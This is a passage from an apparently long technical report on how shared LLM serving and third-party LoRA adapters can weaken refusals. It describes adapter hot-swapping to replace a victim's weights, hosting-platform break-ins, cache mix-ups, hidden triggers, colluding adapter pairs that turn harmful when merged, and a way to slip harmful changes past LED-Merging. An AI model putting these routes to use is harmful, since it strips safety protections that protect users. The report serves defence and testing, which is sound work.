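A hub could also test the adapters' behaviour. Sending 400 harmful requests to each of the 8,530 adapters in the census would produce about 3.4 million replies, which a large company could afford. This would identify adapters that openly weaken refusals, but it would miss most hidden triggers and pairs of adapters that are harmful only when merged.

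### Swapping adapters on a running server

Red Hat also describes a way for an attacker to add an adapter to someone else's server. vLLM has a setting that lets users load and unload adapters while the server is running. The setting is off by default and, according to a warning in the source code, should be used only for local development. Red Hat reports that operators sometimes copy it into live systems by mistake, but gives no figures.

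If the setting is on, anyone who can send requests to the vLLM server over the network can load any adapter file the server can read, use it and unload it with three requests. vLLM logs the requests but doesn't raise an alarm.

In the demonstration, only requests that named the malicious adapter reached it, so other tenants' requests would still go to their own adapters. However, the same commands might let an attacker unload a victim's adapter and load a different one under the same name. The victim's requests would then run on the attacker's weights, and the victim's model could lose its refusals without any change to the base model. Red Hat didn't test this. A provider can prevent it by leaving the setting off and loading only approved adapters when the server starts.

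### Break-ins on shared platforms

The best-known attacks on AI hosting platforms used uploaded code rather than fine-tuned weights. In April 2024, the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had uploaded a malicious pickle model to Hugging Face and run it on Hugging Face's hosted service. The file's code gave Wiz control of the container that held its own model. Weak settings in the surrounding system then gave it wider access, potentially including access to other customers' models. Wiz also found that it could overwrite other customers' software images in a shared store. This could completely change how a customer's application behaved, though Wiz didn't report that anyone had done it.

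A month later, Wiz described a flaw in Replicate, a service that runs models customers upload in software containers. Wiz uploaded a malicious container and used its network connection to reach a queue of many customers' requests. An attacker could have used this access to read other customers' prompts and alter their results. This flaw is closer to cross-tenant interference because a victim's users could have received harmful replies even though the victim's weights were unchanged. Replicate fixed the flaw before Wiz published its report.

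In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a malicious model on Google's Vertex AI could copy other fine-tuned models, including their adapters. The attack required someone to deploy the malicious model in the victim's project, for example after downloading it from a public hub. It exposed models in that project but not those of unrelated customers, and it did not change how the models behaved. Google fixed the problem.

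*Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports another flaw that let malicious AI models run code.

These attacks show that the barriers between customers have failed in real systems, and that attackers who get through them may be able to do far more than weaken a few refusals. They don't show that fine-tuning itself can harm other tenants. Wiz ran code through the file it uploaded, which a customer who can upload only LoRA weights in safetensors format can't do.

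### Why a real case could go unnoticed

Some mix-ups between users are easy to recognize. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT's caching software showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline the same day. Interference with refusals would be much harder to notice, because the reply would still answer the right person's question in normal language, as in the cache mix-ups that Song and colleagues reproduced.

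Even a provider can take weeks to find such a fault. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three bugs in its serving systems had made Claude's replies worse during August and early September. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request. Anthropic's tests had not clearly detected the problems users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could examine. A fault that mixed up adapters could be just as hard to trace, although none of these bugs involved another customer's fine-tuning.

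For a case to become public, a customer would first have to notice that its model had begun answering requests it used to refuse. The customer would then have to rule out ordinary randomness, a change by the provider and the effects of its own fine-tuning. Only the provider could have the records needed to trace the change to another tenant, and it may not have kept them. The provider would also have to choose to publish its findings.

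Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. Song and colleagues could examine vLLM because its code is public, but they couldn't do the same with a company's private serving system. An outsider could open two accounts with a provider and test whether one affects the other, but couldn't control which machines handled the requests. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers.

The lack of reports is still some evidence against frequent, obvious failures. OpenAI alone has had thousands of organizations as fine-tuning customers, so if other tenants' adapters often made models comply with obviously harmful requests, somebody would probably have noticed. The lack of reports is weaker evidence against rare or subtle failures, because most of them could stay hidden. If only one case in a hundred were noticed, traced and published, a figure assumed here for illustration, there would be a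 60% chance of seeing no public report after 50 cases. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 300 cases.

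## Tests of isolation, screening and safer merging

The best-tested safeguard against interference between tenants is a fix for shared caches, which stopped wrong matches in its developers' tests with almost no loss of speed. Screening an adapter's weights has worked only on a few adapters made for one study. Researchers have tested most methods for safer merging against accidental damage, but not against a malicious contributor.

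### Repairing the cache key

Two requests need different cache keys if their settings would produce different stored results, or if the operator doesn't allow them to share. Song and colleagues call this rule the KV provenance contract. It is hard to follow, partly because two parts of the serving software build the key separately. In vLLM, a scheduler searches the store before the model reads a prompt, and a worker saves the results afterwards. The scheduler has information about which adapter the request uses, but the worker may not. If only the scheduler adds the adapter to the key, the worker saves results under a key that the scheduler never looks up, and legitimate sharing stops without any error message.

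The repair works as follows:

1. When a machine starts, it computes a short code from the settings that stay fixed while it runs, which are the precision and version of its weights and the format of its cache.
2. Each request carries a second code for its adapter and its salt.
3. The scheduler and the worker both combine these codes with the text to build the key.

On SGLang, the adapter's code is the content fingerprint described earlier, so a renamed copy can still reuse the original's cache. On vLLM, the code depends only on the adapter's name, so the code presumably wouldn't change if a tenant replaced the weights and kept the name. An operator can avoid that problem by giving every version a new name.

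Song and colleagues changed each of the five settings in turn on both of the vLLM storage paths they repaired. With the repair on, the second machine loaded none of the first machine's results when the settings differed, and still reused all of them when the settings matched. Turning the repair off brought back the wrong matches. The researchers also simulated a model update in which a newly started machine read a store filled by the old version. Without the repair, all 100 requests received outdated results and accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% with the repair.

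The repair changed the wait for a reply's first token by at most 0.34 milliseconds, far less than the 3 milliseconds by which repeated runs differed. Its main drawback is the extra storage it needs, because each configuration now has its own copy of the same text. Twelve prompt openings took 214 MB with one configuration and 856 MB with four. When the store was too small for all the copies, the wait rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. A provider with hundreds of adapters that share a template would need to plan for this.

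The repair protects only against differences in listed settings. To show this, Song and colleagues left out the rotary base, a setting that affects how a model represents the position of each token. Two configurations that differed only in this setting received the same key until the researchers added it to the list. They also wrote a checker that changes one setting at a time and reports any change that alters the stored results but not the key. The checker can test only the settings that an engineer thinks of.

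### Separating caches by customer

A provider can also choose not to share cached results between customers. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates prompt caches by organization, Anthropic by workspace, Azure OpenAI by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. vLLM does not separate users' caches by default. Song and colleagues mention one commercial service whose documentation describes a cache shared across all its machines, with no isolation between customer accounts.

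If each customer has a separate cache, one customer's stored results can't reach another customer, even if the cache key leaves out the adapter. Results stored for one adapter could still reach another within the same account, which matters to a company that runs several adapters.

Keeping each customer's cache completely separate wastes computation when many customers use the same opening text, so CacheSolidarity allows some sharing. Suppose a support service starts every prompt with the same instructions, followed by a customer's name. The first user's request fills the cache, and the system records who created each entry. When a second user reuses the instructions, the system flags the point where the two prompts diverge. After that, other users can reuse the instructions but nothing beyond them, so an attacker who guesses the first customer's name doesn't get a faster reply that would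 confirm the guess.

Compared with complete separation, this design reused up to 70% more cached text and cut delays by up to 30%. Its checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request. It protected about 96% of the prompts that contained private information. It can't protect a secret in the first cached block of a prompt, or one that the attacker guesses correctly before anyone else has reused the text. Pennas and colleagues recommend complete separation for anyone who needs absolute security.

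CacheSolidarity protects confidentiality, not model behaviour. It deliberately lets users share cached results for the opening of a prompt, which is harmless only if their models would compute the same results. If the cache key left out the adapter, a tenant would still receive another tenant's results for the opening, which can be enough to cause errors. Operators therefore still need a correct cache key when they use CacheSolidarity.

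### Keeping each adapter with its owner

*Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) proposes a service in which the provider runs only the frozen base layers and each tenant runs its own adapter. The tenant's program computes attention and keeps the KV cache. When it reaches a base layer, it sends its input x to the provider, which processes it in a batch with other tenants' inputs and returns Wx. The tenant's program then adds BAx from its adapter and continues to the next layer. If tenants run their programs on their own machines, the provider can't mix up adapters or caches, because it never has them.

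The provider could still try to work out an adapter from the inputs it sees, so the tenant can add random noise n to each input x. The provider returns W(x + n), and the tenant subtracts Wn, which it obtained in advance. If W is 3, x is 2 and n is 5, the provider returns 21, and the tenant subtracts 15 to get the correct answer, 6.

Training a single adapter for Llama 2 13B this way took 25% to 70% longer per step than the standard method. Sharing made up for this when there were many adapters. On two GPUs, Symbiosis trained eight adapters in half the time the standard method needed for four.

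Running the tenant's program elsewhere could be slow, because a model has hundreds of base layers of this kind. If each token required 200 consecutive exchanges, an extra millisecond per exchange would add a fifth of a second per token. Gupta and colleagues found the speed acceptable on their network.

Symbiosis still batches different tenants' inputs at the base layers, so rounding can depend on other traffic. The researchers measured speed and memory with random inputs and did not test refusals.

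### Fixed-order arithmetic and dedicated machines

Batch-invariant kernels are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In Kadadekar's reruns, using them stopped safety results from changing with batch size. But they can't correct a wrong cache match or an expert that has reached capacity, because those faults change which numbers the GPU adds.

Rounding rarely affects refusals, so the main safety benefit of a fixed order may be that it makes other faults easier to find. If the operator also turns off random word choice, a tenant's replies should be identical whether or not other tenants are active, and any difference would indicate a real fault. On standard software, an engineer would first have to rule out ordinary rounding as the cause.

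Giving a tenant its own machines removes other tenants from its batches and GPU memory, but it doesn't help if those machines still read from a shared cache store. It can be expensive, since a tenant with little traffic leaves most of its GPU idle. None of the studies here compared refusals on shared and dedicated hardware, so the benefit of dedicated machines is inferred from how they work.

| Safeguard | Interference it prevents | What it leaves | Cost |
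|---|---|---|---|
| Complete cache key | Reuse of results computed under the wrong adapter or settings | Settings nobody listed, effects of shared batches | No clear delay, more storage |
| Separate cache for each customer | Reuse of another customer's stored results | Mix-ups between adapters in one account | Less reuse of common text |
| CacheSolidarity | None, since it protects confidentiality | Changes to replies | 0.007 ms per request, slightly less reuse |
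| Symbiosis | Mix-ups of adapters or caches by the provider | Effects of shared batches | 25% to 70% longer training steps for a single adapter |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Rounding differences caused by batch size | Wrong cache matches, full experts | Usually slower |
| Dedicated machines | Effects of shared batches and GPU memory | Mix-ups through a shared cache store | More GPUs |

### Screening an adapter by its weights

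None of these measures would stop a tenant from choosing a harmful adapter. A hub or provider could test each adapter's replies before accepting it, but checking only the weights would take less computation because the model wouldn't have to generate text. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this idea on 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

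Paul trained ten healthy adapters to imitate replies that people had preferred. Eighteen others came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. Paul reversed the preferences, so that some of these adapters favoured harmful replies and others unhelpful ones. Paul built the remaining ten without training, by inserting chosen directions into the weights, a method based on activation steering.

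For every modified layer, Paul calculated the adapter's weight change, BA, and measured its size, how evenly it spread across directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of a typical healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on 23 adapters correctly sorted 11 others into healthy and altered.

The classifier's eleven correct answers out of eleven are consistent with a true error rate as high as about 24%. The healthy adapters and most of the altered ones were also trained by different methods. The study describes no adapter trained by DPO on ordinary preferences, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize DPO instead of harm. The classifier also perfectly separated adapters trained on reversed harmlessness preferences from those trained on reversed helpfulness preferences. This comparison is fairer because both groups used the same method and settings, but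 the test included only five adapters.

Paul also checked whether the weights predicted behaviour, using 330 harmful requests. Models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2% on average, those trained on reversed helpfulness with 15.3%, and those trained on reversed harmlessness with 26.6%. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's score and the harmful response rate had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of this correlation came from the gap between healthy and altered adapters. The classifier gave nearly all the altered adapters the same score, so it couldn't identify the most dangerous ones.

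The method failed on adapters made in a different way. A classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters rated every steering adapter less suspicious than every DPO adapter. However, the steering adapters produced incoherent text, and GPT-4o judged none of 300 replies harmful, so the failure is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a working adapter trained by another method. Paul recommends calibrating the screen separately for each training method, which a hub could do only if it knew how each adapter was made.

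### What screening one adapter at a time can't certify

Paul did not test adapters trained for several goals at once, such as a useful skill and a hidden harmful behaviour. An attacker would probably publish that kind, because people have little reason to download an adapter that does nothing useful.

Screening adapters individually also can't establish how they will behave together. The colluding pairs described earlier passed behavioural tests separately and failed only when merged. Their weights might look unusual, but Paul did not test such pairs.

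Merging can also make models less safe when no contributor is malicious. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged two public models based on Llama 2 13B, a general assistant and a coding model. On their own, the models complied with 28.25% and 15.5% of HarmBench requests. Simply adding their task vectors produced a model that complied with 37%. A screen that checked each model separately and accepted both would have missed this increase, however accurate it was.

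### Choosing which changes to merge

The simplest way to repair a fine-tuned model is to blend it with the chat model it came from. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on three model families and four kinds of training data, including medical conversations and code. Fine-tuning made the models comply with more harmful requests in every case. Blending often brought the rate of harmful compliance close to the original model's while maintaining or improving performance on the new task. Because blending requires no safety data or further training, more complicated methods should be expected to outperform it.

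In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) repair only the layers that seem to have become unsafe. They first subtract the plain base model's weights from the chat model's to estimate what safety training changed in each layer. They then project the change that fine-tuning made to each layer onto that estimate and measure the cosine similarity between the change and its projection.

Suppose safety training moved a layer in the direction (1, 0). A fine-tuned change of (3, 1) has the projection (3, 0) onto that direction, and the similarity between the change and its projection is 0.95. For a change of (1, 3), the projection is (1, 0) and the similarity is 0.32. With a threshold of 0.7, SafeMERGE would keep the first change and blend the second with the same layer of an adapter trained on safe replies. That adapter needs at most a few thousand examples, and an engineer can reuse it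 for other tasks.

SafeMERGE repairs one party's model and doesn't merge two tenants' adapters. A team could repair each adapter before merging them, but would still have to test the merged model.

LED-Merging does combine models trained for different purposes. Ma, Liu and colleagues start from a plain base model and choose weights in three steps:

1. They estimate how important each weight is to a task by multiplying its value by its gradient on examples of that task, ignoring the sign.
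2. From each task vector, they keep only the changes to weights that rank as important in both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
3. If two task vectors would change the same weight, they discard both changes and leave that weight at its base value.

Suppose this selects weights 1 and 2 for the chat model and weights 2 and 3 for a mathematics model. The merged model takes weight 1 from the chat model and weight 3 from the mathematics model. Every other weight keeps its base value, including weight 2, which is selected for both models.

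*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the third method, which is for merging image classifiers that may contain backdoors. The person merging the models doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so the method searches for small changes to images that mislead the merged model in a similar way. It then finds the weights that react most strongly to these changes and resets them to their original values. It also resets weights where different tasks interfere, and it alternates between the two searches to balance safety and accuracy.

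The table compares SafeMERGE with the fine-tuned model, LED-Merging with simple addition, and the safety-aware subspace method with a leading earlier merging method. The safety column gives the harmful response rate for language models and the backdoor success rate for image classifiers.

| Method and test | Safety: without → with (lower is safer) | Task score: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMERGE, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 28.3% → 8.8% | 78.2% → 78.5% |
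| SafeMERGE, Qwen2 7B, mathematics | 25.3% → 8.2% | 70.1% → 72.9% |
| SafeMERGE, Llama 2 7B, medical questions | 12.5% → 8.1% | 72.6% → 72.2% |
| LED-Merging, Llama 3 8B, chat and coding | 38.0% → 14.8% | 37.8% → 47.2% |
| LED-Merging, Mistral 7B, chat and mathematics | 55.8% → 16.0% | 60.9% → 50.3% |
| Safety-aware subspace, 2 of 6 classifiers backdoored | 70.8% → 64.5% | 88.7% → 89.8% |
| Safety-aware subspace, 4 of 6 classifiers backdoored | 44.5% → 34.0% | 88.6% → 87.8% |

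SafeMERGE has the best results for repairing a language model whose safety was damaged by accident. On Llama 3.1 and both generations of Qwen tested, the repaired model was safer than the original chat model and at least as good at the new task as the unrepaired one. The tests used direct requests, without jailbreaks. Mixing safety examples into the original training was sometimes nearly as effective, so a developer who controls the training may not need SafeMERGE. It is more useful to someone who has only the finished adapter.

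LED-Merging's safety gains came with a large loss in mathematics performance. The paper's abstract says that the method preserves 95% of useful performance, but in the main text one Llama 3 merge kept only 66.3% of the mathematics model's score. Even that figure may overstate the merge's value, because the Llama 3 chat model scored 81% on GSM8K before merging and the merged model scored 50% to 52%. With Mistral, the merged model scored 50.3% and the chat model 50.2%, though the merged model did better on a harder mathematics test. A user who wanted a safe model for school mathematics would have done as well or better with the chat model alone.

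Both effects seem to come from discarding weights. When the researchers skipped the third step on Mistral, the mathematics score rose to 72.9%, but the model complied with 63% of harmful requests. Much of the safety gain therefore seems to come from leaving out changes that the mathematics skill needed.

Of these methods, only the safety-aware subspace was tested against contributions built to cause harm, and it offered modest protection. With two backdoored classifiers in the merge, the trigger still worked on 64.5% of images from the attacked tasks. Merging also made an honest contributor's house-number classifier more vulnerable, raising the share of its images on which the trigger produced the attacker's label from 36% to 47%. Adding a clean classifier for each attacked task lowered the trigger's average success rate across all six tasks from 36% to 25%.

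These results are for image classifiers with triggers and may not apply to refusals. SafeMERGE, LED-Merging and simple blending were developed to address accidental damage, and their papers report no tests against a malicious language model or a colluding pair. Ma, Liu and colleagues warn that attackers could adapt to their method. For example, an attacker might put a harmful change in weights that no other contributor's task vector modifies, and the third step would leave it in place.

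### A procedure for two third-party adapters

Suppose a company wants to use two adapters made by different strangers, one for medical questions and one for coding. It should first decide whether it needs to merge them. If each request needs only one skill, the company can avoid the risks of merging by serving the adapters separately.

**1. The team records what it is testing.** It saves hashes of the base model and both adapters, and notes the merging method, scaling factor, precision and serving engine version.

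**2. The team tests each adapter alone.** It sends the same requests to the chat model with and without each adapter. These should include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that an overly cautious model might refuse. Screening the weights could help the team decide which adapters to test first, but adapters that pass the screen should still be tested.

**3. Test the exact combination.** If the company merges the adapters, it sends the same requests to the final merged file, with the system prompt and precision that its customers will use. Invented results for 400 harmful requests might look like this:

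| Model | Harmful requests it complied with |
|---|---|
| Chat model | 12 |
| Chat model with medical adapter | 15 |
| Chat model with coding adapter | 14 |
| Merged model | 34 |

If the two adapters' effects added up, the merged model would comply with about 17 requests. It complies with twice as many, so the separate tests would not have predicted this. To check that the result isn't chance, the team looks at the requests where the merged model and the chat model differ. In a hypothetical case, the merged model newly complies with 25 requests and newly refuses 3. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven towards compliance would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

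The team could then lower the scaling factor or repair one of the adapters. If it tries many settings and picks the one with the best safety score, that score will probably overstate how safe the model is, so the team should hold back a second set of requests for testing the final version.

**4. If the adapters stay separate, the team tests the serving system.** The team turns off random word choice and records the medical adapter's replies with an empty cache. It then sends the same prompts through the coding adapter on one machine, and then through the medical adapter on another. The team uses two machines because a single machine's local cache can hide a fault in the shared store. The prompts need a long shared opening because some systems never store short ones. The medical adapter's replies should match the first set, apart from any differences that also appear when the team repeats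 the first run. The engine's counters should show that it loaded nothing computed under the coding adapter.

**5. Limiting the damage from a hidden trigger.** A model with a hidden trigger may pass every test, so the company can also restrict which data and tools the model can use and check its replies with a separate filter.

**6. The team should repeat the tests after any relevant change.** New weights require steps 2 to 4, even if the file name is the same, and the team should clear the old adapter's cached results so the new one can't reuse them. A new merging method or scaling factor requires step 3. In Ma, Liu and colleagues' tests on Mistral, changing how many weights the merge kept moved the harmful response rate from 7.75% to more than 25%. For separate adapters, a new version of the engine or its cache connector requires step 4, because versions can differ in what their cache keys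 include. For a merged model, a new engine requires step 3, because a change in precision or in the formatting around messages could affect refusals.
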